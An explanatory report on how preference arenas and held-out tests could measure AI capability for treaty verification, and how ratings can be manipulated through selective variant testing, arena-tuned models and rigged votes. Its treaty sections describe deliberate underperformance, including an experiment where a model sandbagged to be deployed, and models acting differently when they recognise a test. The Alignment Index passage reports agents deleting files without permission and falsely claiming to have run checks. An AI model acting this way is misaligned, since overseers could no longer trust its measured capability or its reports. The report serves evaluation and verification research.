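# Independent held-out tests and preference voting as measures of AI capability that resist manipulation

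## What a capability measurement is for, and what it means to manipulate one

A capability signal is a published number or ranking from which an outsider infers what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do. Companies quote these signals when they launch products, and governments use them to help gauge how advanced foreign laboratories are. Most well-known signals come from preference arenas or evaluators. A preference arena is a website where users compare two anonymous models' outputs and vote, and the site turns the votes into ratings. The best known belongs to Arena, a company formerly called LMArena and Chatbot Arena. Evaluators such as Artificial Analysis, Epoch AI and METR run models on fixed sets of tasks and publish the scores.

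Both kinds of signal developed in a commercial setting. An international agreement on AI could put them to a different use, because its terms might refer to what models can do. A monitoring body, which the parties appoint to check that they keep the agreement, would then have to measure those capabilities. It would need measurements that stay reliable even when the measured party would much prefer a different result.

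### Why an agreement might refer to capability

Proposals to limit AI by treaty often cap the amount of computation used to train a model rather than its capability. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The European Union's AI Act uses the same proxy, presuming that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk (*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, 2026). Computation is practical to limit because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors can find and count.

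But computation is only a stand-in for capability. Better algorithms and data get more out of the same number of operations, so models trained at the limit keep improving even when the limit doesn't change. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, therefore expects that even a cap below current practice would not pause progress. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous capabilities, and Article XIII of their draft uses model evaluations to decide whether the thresholds need revising. Their chart of existing models gives each model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.

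A treaty could also refer to capability directly, most simply by setting a limit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that a model must score below some value Y on a specific risk test. A treaty could also use a score as a trigger, so that crossing it would bring in inspectors or oblige the developer to add safeguards while development continued. AI companies already have such triggers. Sixteen developers signed up to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024, and companies have since published their own thresholds, which *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes as largely qualitative. For instance, OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyberattacks applies once a model removes bottlenecks to large-scale operations, such as by automating end-to-end attacks on reasonably hardened targets, but someone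 still has to decide which test result meets that description.

A score could also be used to check what a party has declared. If a government reports that its laboratories are making slow progress, testing their models is a more direct check than counting chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives this as a reason for states to evaluate each other's systems.

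As of early December 2026, no international agreement in force sets a capability limit that anyone checks with tests. The accord that President Trump and AI executives signed on 29 September 2026 sets voluntary standards, under which "independent auditors" assess whether systems work as their designers intended (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). It does not legally compel the signatories (Mahmood, *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, 2026). In November the United States and China agreed to keep humans in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side had explained how this would work when Udinmwen reported on the agreement (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The San Francisco Declaration, which officials from ten countries signed the same month, concerns the unauthorised transfer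 or misuse of technology (Combs, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, 2026).

Domestic rules also mostly target uses. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts 90 prohibitions on uses of AI and 24 on capabilities, and only about a fifth of those 24 are binding.

### Why the measured party cannot supply the number

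The easiest way to learn what a model can do is to ask its developer. Scher and Thiergart include self-reported evaluations among their options but say that these provide "very little confidence" on their own. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) found in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that companies often rely on internal, proprietary tests for their thresholds, so a third party struggles to tell whether a model has crossed one.

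Self-reports are still useful because they give an inspector something definite to check. Baker and colleagues build their whole scheme around declarations, which a verifier tests for accuracy and completeness. But checking a self-reported number requires a second number from a source the declaring party does not control.

How good that second number must be is partly a political decision. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls the nuclear test-ban talks of early 1963, when the Soviet Union had offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but the two figures came from the governments, each judging how much doubt it could accept. The talks produced no comprehensive ban, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed intrusive checks.

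### Two ways of measuring from outside

Suppose a visitor to Arena asks for a polite letter to a landlord about a broken boiler. The site shows two letters side by side, without naming the models that wrote them, and the visitor votes for the better one. There is no answer key, so ratings based on many such votes measure which model's answers people preferred.

An evaluator-run test has an answer key or another fixed scoring rule. When Epoch AI (2024) opened its benchmarking hub, it tested leading models on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, and on MATH Level 5, the hardest part of a collection of school competition problems. It said it did this because the AI community often relies on laboratories' own claims about their models. METR works similarly but reports a time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long skilled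 humans take, at which it predicts a model will succeed half the time.

Outside evaluators usually have only API access to a model, which lets them send inputs and receive outputs over a network but does not give them the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up). The network address they query is called the endpoint, and users cannot see what runs behind it. The test harness is the software, prompts, tools and scoring rules an evaluator uses to run a model on a set of tasks. Changing the harness can change the score even when the model stays the same.

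Contamination is the presence of test questions, answers or close copies of them in a model's training data. A model trained on this material can recall answers it was supposed to work out. An evaluator can prevent this by using a held-out test, whose questions, answers or both stay hidden from the developers of the models tested.

### Manipulation resistance

How well a capability signal resists manipulation depends on who could distort the number, in which direction, what resources they would need, and how likely they are to be detected. These details are more informative than whether someone can "game" the test, which is often all people ask, because the answer to that is nearly always yes. A voter on an arena can cast dishonest votes, and a developer can also retrain the model. The model may also shift its own score if it recognises a test and behaves differently.

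Cost and detection belong together, and a little arithmetic shows how. Suppose a distortion is worth G to whoever attempts it and costs c to carry out. With probability p the evaluator detects it, in which case the cheat loses the gain and pays a penalty L. The attempt is worth making if

(1 − p) × G > p × L + c

If, for illustration, G = 100, L = 300 and c = 5, the break-even value of p is 95/400, or about 24%. Cheating is then profitable if the evaluator catches one attempt in five, but not if the evaluator catches one in three. G and L depend on where the test is used, so the same test with the same safeguards can be good enough in one setting and far too weak in another.

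A developer can also usually cheat in more than one way. Baker and colleagues observe that a party trying to avoid detection will pick the route least likely to be detected, so a verification scheme is about as strong as its weakest check. If an evaluator notices only one time in ten that a developer has swapped the model behind the endpoint, raising the detection rate for leaked questions from 80% to 99% adds almost no protection. Baker and colleagues treat this as a rule of thumb, since it ignores small violations spread over several routes and cases where the least visible route is too expensive to use.

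### Accuracy and relevance are separate matters

A tamper-proof signal can still be a poor guide. One reason is that the number may be far from the quantity it estimates even when nobody interferes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, ran from 5 to 66 hours. The interval was this wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving few that could set an upper bound. If a treaty had set a limit of 20 hours, better security around the tasks would not have shown whether the model exceeded it.

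The other reason is irrelevance. A test may be precise and impossible to tamper with, yet measure something other than what the agreement is about. Lee notes that most benchmarks use well-defined, self-contained tasks that are easy to verify, whereas much real work depends on other people and changing goals. Writing a more exact rule does not necessarily help. Participants interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) described a "specification problem", in which the more precisely someone defines a threshold, for instance as a benchmark score, the less well it tracks the risk it is meant to capture. One participant considered red lines the crudest possible form of supervision but also the most trustworthy.

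Finke faces the same tension in considering when to loosen a treaty limit. Unambiguous conditions tend to track the underlying risk less well, and in Finke's scenario, tracking the risk matters more than ease of verification. A government that expected the other side to cheat might well put ease of verification first.

### Overstating and understating

A company selling a model gains by overstating its capability, while a party bound by a capability limit gains by understating it. A commercial test's defences against overstating may therefore do nothing against understating when the test is borrowed to check compliance with a limit.

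Take one model and one test, with 200 held-out questions. Doing its best, the model answers 140 of them correctly, or 70%.

A developer is launching a model that scored 70% on a held-out test, and a rival's model scored 72%. Five more correct answers would put the developer ahead. If the questions had leaked, the developer could easily gain those five by training on them. Because the questions have not leaked, the held-out test prevents this manipulation and the score stays at 70%.

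If the same model were instead subject to a treaty that forbids deploying anything scoring above 60%, the developer would need 20 more wrong answers. It could get them without seeing the questions in advance, by giving the model a hidden instruction to fail some of the hard ones. A model can answer a new question wrongly as easily as one it has memorised, so keeping the questions secret, which protected the test at the launch, offers little protection here. In the terms used above, c is tiny, G is the value of being allowed to deploy, and p may be low because a deliberate mistake can look just like an honest one.

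*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes a similar but small experiment, in which researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematical research and told it that it would not be deployed if more than 50% of its answers were correct. The model scored lower than it did without the deployment condition, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. This shows that a ceiling can lower a score without any tampering with the test, though it does not show how often models would underperform unprompted.

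High and low scores are different kinds of evidence. A model that solves unseen problems without outside help has shown that it can solve them, so a held-out score gives a floor for its capability. A treaty limit requires assurance that the model could not have done better, which a low score doesn't provide, because the cause might be inability, a poor test harness or deliberate failure. Evaluators try to get that assurance through elicitation, which means finding the prompts, tools and computing budget with which a model does its best. Scher and Thiergart would like proof that elicitation was sufficient even against deliberate underperformance, but warn that this "may be impossible for sufficiently advanced AI systems".

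Selling a model limits how much its developer can understate its capability. Customers would notice if the model failed everywhere, so the developer would want it to fail only when an inspector is testing it. Baker and colleagues think a dishonest developer might recognise a test by its prompts or the network address they come from, though they add that this may be difficult. A developer that keeps a model only for its own use does not face this limit.

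Some treaty clauses could instead reward overstating a model's capability. Baker and colleagues list a possible rule that would oblige parties to share access to their best-performing models. A party that wanted to keep its best model to itself would have reason to overstate the capability of the one it handed over. A company with its own safety thresholds can want the same model to score high for the launch announcement and low on the tests that would oblige it to add safeguards.

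## How preference arenas turn votes into ratings

A visitor to a preference arena can type any prompt and then reads answers from two anonymous models. The visitor can continue the conversation with both models before voting for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, asked for comparisons rather than scores because it is hard to get a large crowd to apply the same marking scheme.

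The site shows the models' names only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast once the names are visible do not count towards the ratings, and the site draws a new pair after each vote. A visitor could identify the models by asking who made them, so Chiang and colleagues filtered out conversations containing the names of models or companies.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that since May 2026 the leaderboard has also included votes from ordinary one-model chats, 10% of which the site turns into battles between two randomly drawn models. In these battles, visitors favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation. Arena estimates both biases and removes them with the technique it uses for style control, described below.

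### The Bradley-Terry model

Arena converts votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. It gives each AI model a single number R and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference between their numbers:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If models A and B have equal ratings, A has a 50% chance of winning a vote between them. If A is 20 points ahead, its chance is 1/(1 + 10^(−20/400)) = 1/1.89, or about 53%. A 100-point lead gives 64%, and a 400-point lead gives odds of ten to one. Elo ratings in chess use the same scale.

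On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) rated Gemini 4 Carbon first among 427 models for everyday chat, with 1,527 points. The second model had 1,520 and the fifteenth had 1,493. By the formula, Gemini 4 Carbon would win about 51% of decisive votes against the second and 55% against the fifteenth. A reader who sees only the ranks could imagine much larger differences.

The software chooses the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. Suppose three models meet 100 times per pair. A beats B 60 times, B beats C 60 times, and A beats C 55 times. No set of ratings can reproduce all three results, because the first two imply that A should beat C about 69 times. The best fit puts A 35 points above B and B 35 points above C, which predicts 55 wins for A over B, 55 for B over C, and 60 for A over C. Because the ratings are fitted to all the match-ups together, they can disagree with a particular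 head-to-head result.

Chiang and colleagues drew pairs of closely matched models more often, because votes between such models do more to settle their order. They then weighted each vote by the inverse of the chance of drawing its pair, so a vote on a pair drawn twice as often counts half as much. Without this correction, the site's choice of match-ups could shift the ratings even if every voter were honest.

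### How many votes a rating needs

Voting has sampling error, like any poll. With n votes between two evenly matched models, the standard error of the win share is 0.5/√n. Near even odds, one percentage point of win share is worth about 6.95 rating points, so the standard error of the rating gap is about 347/√n. At 3,000 votes that is roughly 6 points, which is enough to detect a 20-point gap but not a 7-point one. It would take nearly 10,000 votes between the two models for a 7-point gap to be twice its standard error.

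The same arithmetic works approximately for one model's rating when its opponents' ratings are known precisely. It gives a 95% interval of about ±7.5 points at 8,173 votes and ±2.7 at 61,974. In June 2026, Arena (2026) reported ±7 and ±3 for models with those numbers of votes. Ratings in small categories are much noisier. The top-rated model in one category of LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) had only 179 votes and an interval of ±47, and its true rank could have been anywhere from 1st to 38th.

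Arena calls this range the rank spread. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own.

More votes reduce sampling error but not a bias that voters share. If most voters prefer long answers, ratings based on a million votes will still favor models that write them.

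### Ratings have no fixed zero

Adding 500 points to every model's rating would leave the predictions unchanged. A treaty clause forbidding any model "above 1,500 on Arena" would therefore be meaningless unless it also fixed the scale, for example by giving certain old models permanent ratings.

There is good evidence that comparisons between unchanging models are steadier over time than judgments of quality. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models whose versions never changed. In the fourteen pairs that met often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, with an increase in every pair. The share also rose among votes from the same network address, so a change in who was voting cannot be the whole explanation. Although people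 had become harder to please, the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend in 2024.

A monitoring body could use this by keeping several models with public weights in an arena and expressing a limit as a win rate against them. However, these reference models become obsolete. Chen and colleagues estimate that the average model on the site in August 2024 would score 78% against the average from May 2023, a gap of about 220 points in fifteen months. Once a new model wins 99% of the time, the standard error of its rating for a given number of votes is about five times what it is near even odds. The body would have to add newer reference models regularly and link them to the old ones, and each link would add some error.

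### Length, formatting and style control

In 2024 two results puzzled people who followed the leaderboard: GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked very high, and Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than their users expected. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, suspected that voters were rewarding presentation. They added style to the Bradley-Terry fit as a separate influence on the vote. For length alone, the equation is

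log-odds of A beating B = β_A − β_B + γz

where β_A and β_B are the models' strengths and z is the difference in length between the two answers divided by their combined length. Dividing in this way makes a 40-token answer count as much longer than a 20-token one, while 520 tokens against 500 hardly registers (a token is a word or part of a word). If voters lean towards longer answers whichever model writes them, γ comes out positive and absorbs votes that would otherwise have raised the ratings of wordy models. To take an invented value, if γ were 1, a model whose answers ran twice as long as its rivals' would owe about 58 rating points to length. The full version also counts headers, bold text and lists.

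Controlling for these features moved GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini below most frontier models and substantially raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Opus and Llama-3.1-405B. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first place. Length had by far the largest effect of the features tested.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the correction may remove too much. An answer that works through a problem step by step is longer and also more likely to be right, and a regression on existing votes cannot fully separate the effects of length and correctness. The correction may also remove too little, since it covers only the features that somebody thought to include. Arena later added controls for emoji and emotional tone. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival arena's controls for length, formatting and the time an answer takes to load.

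### Answers people like and answers that are right

Style control cannot detect a false statement in a short, plain answer, and voters often cannot either, because people tend to ask about things they do not already know.

To test the crowd's votes, Chiang and colleagues had graduate students check the answers in a sample of 160 battles against outside sources, which took three to five minutes per battle. The crowd's votes agreed with these experts' 73% to 83% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time. Most of the shortfall came from voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. In battles between GPT-4-Turbo and the much weaker Llama-2-13b, the crowd preferred GPT-4-Turbo 81% of the time, while the two experts preferred it 87% and 89% of the time. These rates correspond to rating leads of about 250 points for the crowd and roughly 330 and 370 for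 the experts. The sample is small, but it suggests that voters who don't check facts understate the advantage of a more accurate model.

Newer models make fewer obvious mistakes, which probably makes the remaining ones harder for voters to notice. In July 2026 Arena reported an audit in which AI agents searched the web to check more than two million claims from real conversations. About 87% of the claims in ordinary chats were true, and answers averaged five claims each. If errors were independent, about half of all five-claim answers would contain at least one false claim. Across models, voters' preferences correlated positively but only weakly with factual accuracy, and Arena called the two "largely orthogonal".

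Arena now offers an optional ranking that weights factual accuracy at 25% and votes at 75%. Most of the models that voters like best lose points as the weight on accuracy increases. OpenAI's GPT models rise or stay level, while Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models fall or stay level. The tool that checks accuracy skips any claim that a web search cannot settle, and Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* calls it "very pedantic", so the errors it counts may not be the ones that matter to users.

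### How far ratings agree with other measures

An arena rating averages over whatever people ask, and many everyday requests do not separate strong models from weak ones. Chiang and colleagues showed this by comparing GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b-chat on 30 prompts from each of several topics, with another AI model as judge. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on programming games in Python but only 53% on film recommendations. Taken literally, those win rates imply rating gaps of nearly 600 points and 23 points. A chat rating can therefore place models close together even if their scores on a hard test would differ widely.

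Arena's own leaderboards allow a rough check of whether chat ratings track coding ability in current models. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) ranks models by how well they complete programming tasks. On 22 November, six models, at the same settings, were in the top fifteen on both the chat and coding lists. The rank correlation between their positions on the two lists was about −0.1, where 1 would mean identical order and 0 no relationship. The sample is tiny, and all six models are within 25 points of each other on chat. The correlation across all models on both lists would very likely be much higher, because old models do badly on both. Near the frontier, where a capability limit would probably apply, chat rank does little to predict which models complete coding tasks.

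Disagreement between an arena and a fixed test does not show which is wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues, who built an arena for agents that operate a computer, argue that fixed benchmarks "diverge substantially" from evaluation by real users, and they consider this a flaw in the benchmarks. That seems right if the aim is to predict what users will find helpful. For a treaty concerned with an ability such as automating cyberattacks, popularity with users is mostly irrelevant, and a fixed test of that ability would be more informative even if its tasks were somewhat artificial.

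### The case for arenas

The best argument for an arena is that users keep writing new questions. A developer cannot train a model on the answers to next week's prompts, whereas any fixed set of questions may leak. The prompts are also varied. When Chiang and colleagues sorted them into 600 topics, the largest made up only 1% of the total. In Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, a database entry covering 128,287 arena comparisons, prompts are almost never reused across pairs of models. However, a newly worded prompt may still pose a familiar kind of problem, and a developer can still train a model on the general style that voters like. New prompts also do not prevent vote rigging or stop developers from testing many private variants.

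Arenas also have an advantage if models behave differently when they recognise a test, because a real person's half-finished spreadsheet looks like ordinary use. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report, says Arena made this argument when it raised money in October 2026, claiming that fixed benchmarks fail once a model detects that it is being tested. Arena sells evaluations, so it is not a neutral judge of the alternatives, but its reasoning is sound for what a model can infer from the prompt. A developer might still recognise the requests by their network address and give them special treatment.

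The number of participants also helps. The chat leaderboard was based on 9.2 million votes in late November 2026, far more than any panel of experts could supply. But the voters are not necessarily representative. Chiang and colleagues expected them to be mainly hobbyists and researchers, and 77% of the early conversations were in English.

Outsiders can also check much of the work. LMArena has released *Arena-Rank*, the code that computes its leaderboards, along with samples of the votes. Chen and colleagues could study changing standards only because an earlier log was public. Recomputing the ratings would expose a mistake in the fit, but not dishonest votes or special treatment of a model.

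### Arena in late 2026

Much of Arena's newer work no longer relies on users choosing between two answers. In June 2026 Arena launched a leaderboard for agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Users submitted 160,480 tasks in one week, most often for writing code. An agent's work can take an hour and fill many files, which makes a side-by-side vote impractical.

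The site assigns a model to each session at random and records what happens. Because the assignment is random, each model gets a similar mix of users and tasks on average, so a difference in outcomes is evidence about the model. If 60% of one model's sessions succeeded, compared with 52% for an even mix of all models, its estimated effect would be 8 percentage points. The first version averaged five signals. Three came from users: whether they clicked to approve the result, whether they praised it more than they complained, and whether they accepted the agent's corrections. The other two measured how long an agent took to recover from a failed command and whether it tried to use tools that did not exist.

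These measures are only somewhat more objective than a preference vote. The original success measure still relied on a user pressing a button, and a user may approve a program with a hidden fault. Arena revised the agent leaderboard again on 18 November, and the coding index now has separate scores for task completion, praise, response to correction and reliability with commands. On 22 November, Claude Fable 5.2 led that index by 107 points but ranked eighth for chat. It was second on task completion, 8 points behind Claude Sonnet 5.5, so its large overall lead came from the other signals.

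Small changes in definition can move these scores a lot. Until 30 September 2026, the correction signal measured only how well an agent fixed mistakes that users had pointed out, so agents got no credit for getting things right the first time. The command signal had a similar flaw until 12 October, because it left out sessions in which nothing went wrong. Arena fixed both and explained why, and many models' scores on the command signal shifted even though the models had not changed. A commercial leaderboard should make such improvements, but the parties to a treaty that relied on the scores would need to freeze the definitions or agree in advance on how to change them.

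The new command signal also relies on a language model to decide which failures were the agent's fault, which may introduce another bias. In September, Arena (2026) found that AI judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than humans do, although judging whether a command failed is a narrower task than choosing the better answer. The older leaderboards also use AI judgment now. Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) describes AutoEvals, a feature added in July that ranks models with software trained on millions of past votes. This gives a new model a score before people have voted on it, but the score only predicts what voters would like and carries over any biases in the past votes.

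On 8 October 2026 Arena added an Alignment Index, which covers 27 models and 90,000 agent sessions. It tracks how often agents act without authorisation, attribute things to the wrong source or falsely claim to have finished a task. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest scorers, but Arena found that even frontier models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks that they had not run. The index measures conduct rather than capability. A very capable model and a weak one could both score well, so the index could not replace a test of whether a model had crossed a capability limit.

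## How developers and voters can move an arena rating

Arena's ratings depend on which models developers submit and how visitors vote, so both groups can manipulate them. A developer can test many versions of a model and publish only the best score, or train on prompts that earlier visitors typed. Voters can work out which anonymous model is which and vote for their favourite regardless of its answer.

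### Testing many versions and publishing one

Developers can test a model on the arena before releasing it. LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, published the procedure in March. The site enters the model under a code name, collects votes until its rating settles or the developer withdraws it, and shares the result privately with the developer. A developer who enters several versions can release the one that did best, and the public never learns how the others scored.

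Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, tried to find out how much developers used this option. Most of them worked at Cohere, a company whose models compete on Arena, and they began after noticing that one of their own models came up less often than proprietary rivals. They assembled records of about two million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers. These records leave out private tests, so between January and March 2025 they also ran a program that visited the site, collected 5,864 battles and asked the anonymous models who they were. (A model that reveals its identity voids the vote, so this did not disturb the ratings.)

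Researchers traced 64 private models to ten developers and could not place another 14. Meta had 27, all tested in the run-up to its Llama 4 release in April 2025, while Google had 10 and Amazon had 7. Meta had 16 more on the separate leaderboard for models that read images. These counts are approximate because a model's answers can misidentify its developer. Some of LMArena's own experimental systems were labeled ChatGPT in their answers, and the researchers had to reassign them by hand. The sample was also taken just before a major Meta launch, so it may understate how much other companies test before their own launches.

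The researchers could count Meta's private versions but could not see their ratings, so they could only estimate how much Meta gained by choosing among them.

### How much of the gain is luck

Suppose a developer enters 27 identical copies of one model. Different visitors vote on each copy, so the ratings vary by chance. At 3,000 votes per copy, the standard error is about 6.3 points. The highest of 27 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.0 standard errors above the mean, so the highest-rated copy will be overrated by about 13 points on average. With ten copies the expected gain is about 10 points, and with two it is less than 4.

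An extra 13 points raise a model's chance of winning an even match only from 50% to 52%, but they can change its rank considerably. In the first week of September 2026, the leading model had 1,507 points and the eighth had 1,494, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), so 13 points gained by luck would have brought the eighth level with the first.

This kind of gain fades after release because the luck in the early votes doesn't carry over to new ones. If Arena keeps the 3,000 early votes and collects 3,000 more, the expected surplus halves to about 6 points. After 27,000 new votes it is about 1 point, but by then the developer has already publicized the higher rating from launch day. An arena could remove the surplus at once by discarding all votes cast before release.

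In practice, a developer's versions usually differ, and voters will prefer some to others. Suppose that the true ratings of 27 versions have a standard deviation of 20 points. Sampling noise raises the standard deviation of the observed ratings to about 21, so the top-rated version will look about 42 points better than the average. About 4 of those points are luck, and the other 38 will remain as more votes come in because voters prefer that version.

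Whether those 38 points count as manipulation depends on how the rating is used. Someone choosing a chat assistant may be glad that the developer picked the version people like best. The gain is much harder to interpret as evidence of capability, because the winning version may reason better than the other versions or may just write longer answers in a friendlier tone.

Singh and colleagues simulated the gain, and their result depends almost entirely on how much they assumed the versions differ. The main text reports that testing 20 versions raises the best score by about 50 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 27 points among the observed ratings. A summary box in the same paper still gives about 100 points for 10 versions, which would require a standard deviation of about 65. The researchers had no data on how much real private versions differ, so neither figure is an estimate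 of what Meta gained.

Arena made much the same objection in its published reply, calling the variance "arbitrarily chosen". It calculates a gain of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to nothing as fresh votes arrive. The simple calculation above would give 14 points for 50 copies. Ties probably account for much of the difference, since they make ratings less noisy than the calculation assumes. Arena's figure covers only the gain from luck. Arena regards any larger and lasting gain as a real improvement in the model, and argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model, an argument that works only if "best" means most popular with voters.

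Singh and colleagues also tried the method on the live site by submitting two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small vision model, without telling Arena that they were the same. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was noise. Arena was right, since 17 points is only about 1.1 standard errors for these two ratings, but noise still helps a developer who may publish whichever score is higher.

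Two differently tuned versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models ranked between them. The gap is a little over twice its standard error, so at least part of it is probably real. This suggests that final candidates for the same release can differ by tens of points, but one pair is very weak evidence of how much they usually differ.

### Llama 4 Maverick

The best-known case of a developer tuning a model for the arena occurred in early April 2025. Meta's launch announcement for Llama 4 Maverick, which Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, advertised "an experimental chat version" that had scored 1,417 on LMArena. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, that score ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Meta released a different version for download, and users soon noticed that it lacked the expressive,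 emoji-filled style of the version on the leaderboard.

Meta had labelled its entry "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". The heise online article *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions, but that Meta had not made clear that the freely available model would perform differently. Meta replied that it experimented with all sorts of variants and had optimised this one for chat.

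In a statement on 8 April, which Willison also reproduced, LMArena said that Meta's reading of the policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to please voters. LMArena released more than 2,000 of the model's battles and promised to rate the downloadable version and update its rules to support "fair, reproducible evaluations". The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests but struggle with long context tasks* (2025) reported that the experimental version's answers in these battles were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

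When LMArena rated the downloadable version, it ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to AINews. A fall from second place to below the previous year's models is far too large to be sampling luck. Voters did prefer the experimental version, and its rating may have been a fair measure of how much they liked it, but it was misleading as a rating of the model Meta released.

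Users could spot the difference because they could run the released model themselves. If the model had been available only through an endpoint, they would have had to look for indirect signs of a substitution.

### Training on the arena's own data

A developer can also use the arena to learn what visitors ask. A developer that hosts its own model sees every prompt sent to that model. If the model runs on somebody else's servers, the developer has to rely on publicly released data or ask the arena for a sample, which LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* caps at 20% of the votes.

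Singh and colleagues estimated each developer's share of the data from the number of battles its models had fought. OpenAI received 20.4% and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) together received 29.7% and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%. Developers get more data by testing more versions and by having their models appear in more battles. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI took part in 34% of battles, compared with 3.3% for the start-up Reka.

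Arena disputed the impression that open models get almost nothing, and put their share at 40.9%. It objected that the figure of about 9% leaves out open-weight models such as Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. The disagreement is mostly about definitions, since the researchers' two open categories add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's number. Arena confirmed that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give visitors a better experience.

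Old prompts are useful to developers because visitors repeat them. Cohere logged 197,217 single-message prompts that the arena sent to Cohere's models between November 2024 and April 2025. On average, about 20% of a month's prompts were duplicates or close copies, and 7.3% of the December prompts reappeared word for word in January. Arena removes duplicates before releasing its public datasets, so they don't show this repetition. Most of an arena's prompts are still new, but fewer than its constant supply of new visitors suggests.

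To see how much such data could help, Singh and colleagues gave three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model the same length of training, with arena conversations making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the material. They compared each copy with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult English prompts taken from the arena, with GPT-4o as judge. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects.

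| Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper's headline relative gain of "up to 112%" is the rise from 23.5% to 49.9%, or 26 percentage points. Applied literally, the rating formula would turn that rise into a gain of about 205 points, but the exam scores did not improve.

Arena fairly objected that the experiment used no human votes, so it does not support a claim about Chatbot Arena itself. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard rankings have a 98.6% correlation with arena rankings, but a correlation across models trained in the usual ways may not hold for one trained specifically on arena prompts. No copy of the model was trained on conversations from another chat site, so the experiment also cannot separate the value of this arena's prompts from the value of chat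 data in general. It does show that a model can get much better at answering arena-style questions without getting better at an academic exam, which would concern someone using the rating to measure capability.

Singh and colleagues suspect that companies use the prompts they receive, but they did not show that any particular company had trained on them. They add that a developer can benefit without training on the prompts, for example by using them to decide what other training data to collect.

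### Dishonest votes

A dishonest voter has to know which of the two anonymous answers came from the model they want to help. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), a study by researchers at Google and four universities, found that simple software could recognise a chosen model's answers with more than 95% accuracy for most of the 22 models tested. A developer can recognise its own model even more easily.

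The researchers then simulated attacks on an offline copy of the leaderboard built from about 1.7 million real votes. They counted both the dishonest votes and all the prompts an attacker would have to submit while waiting for the right model to appear.

| Change in rank | Dishonest votes | Prompts submitted |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
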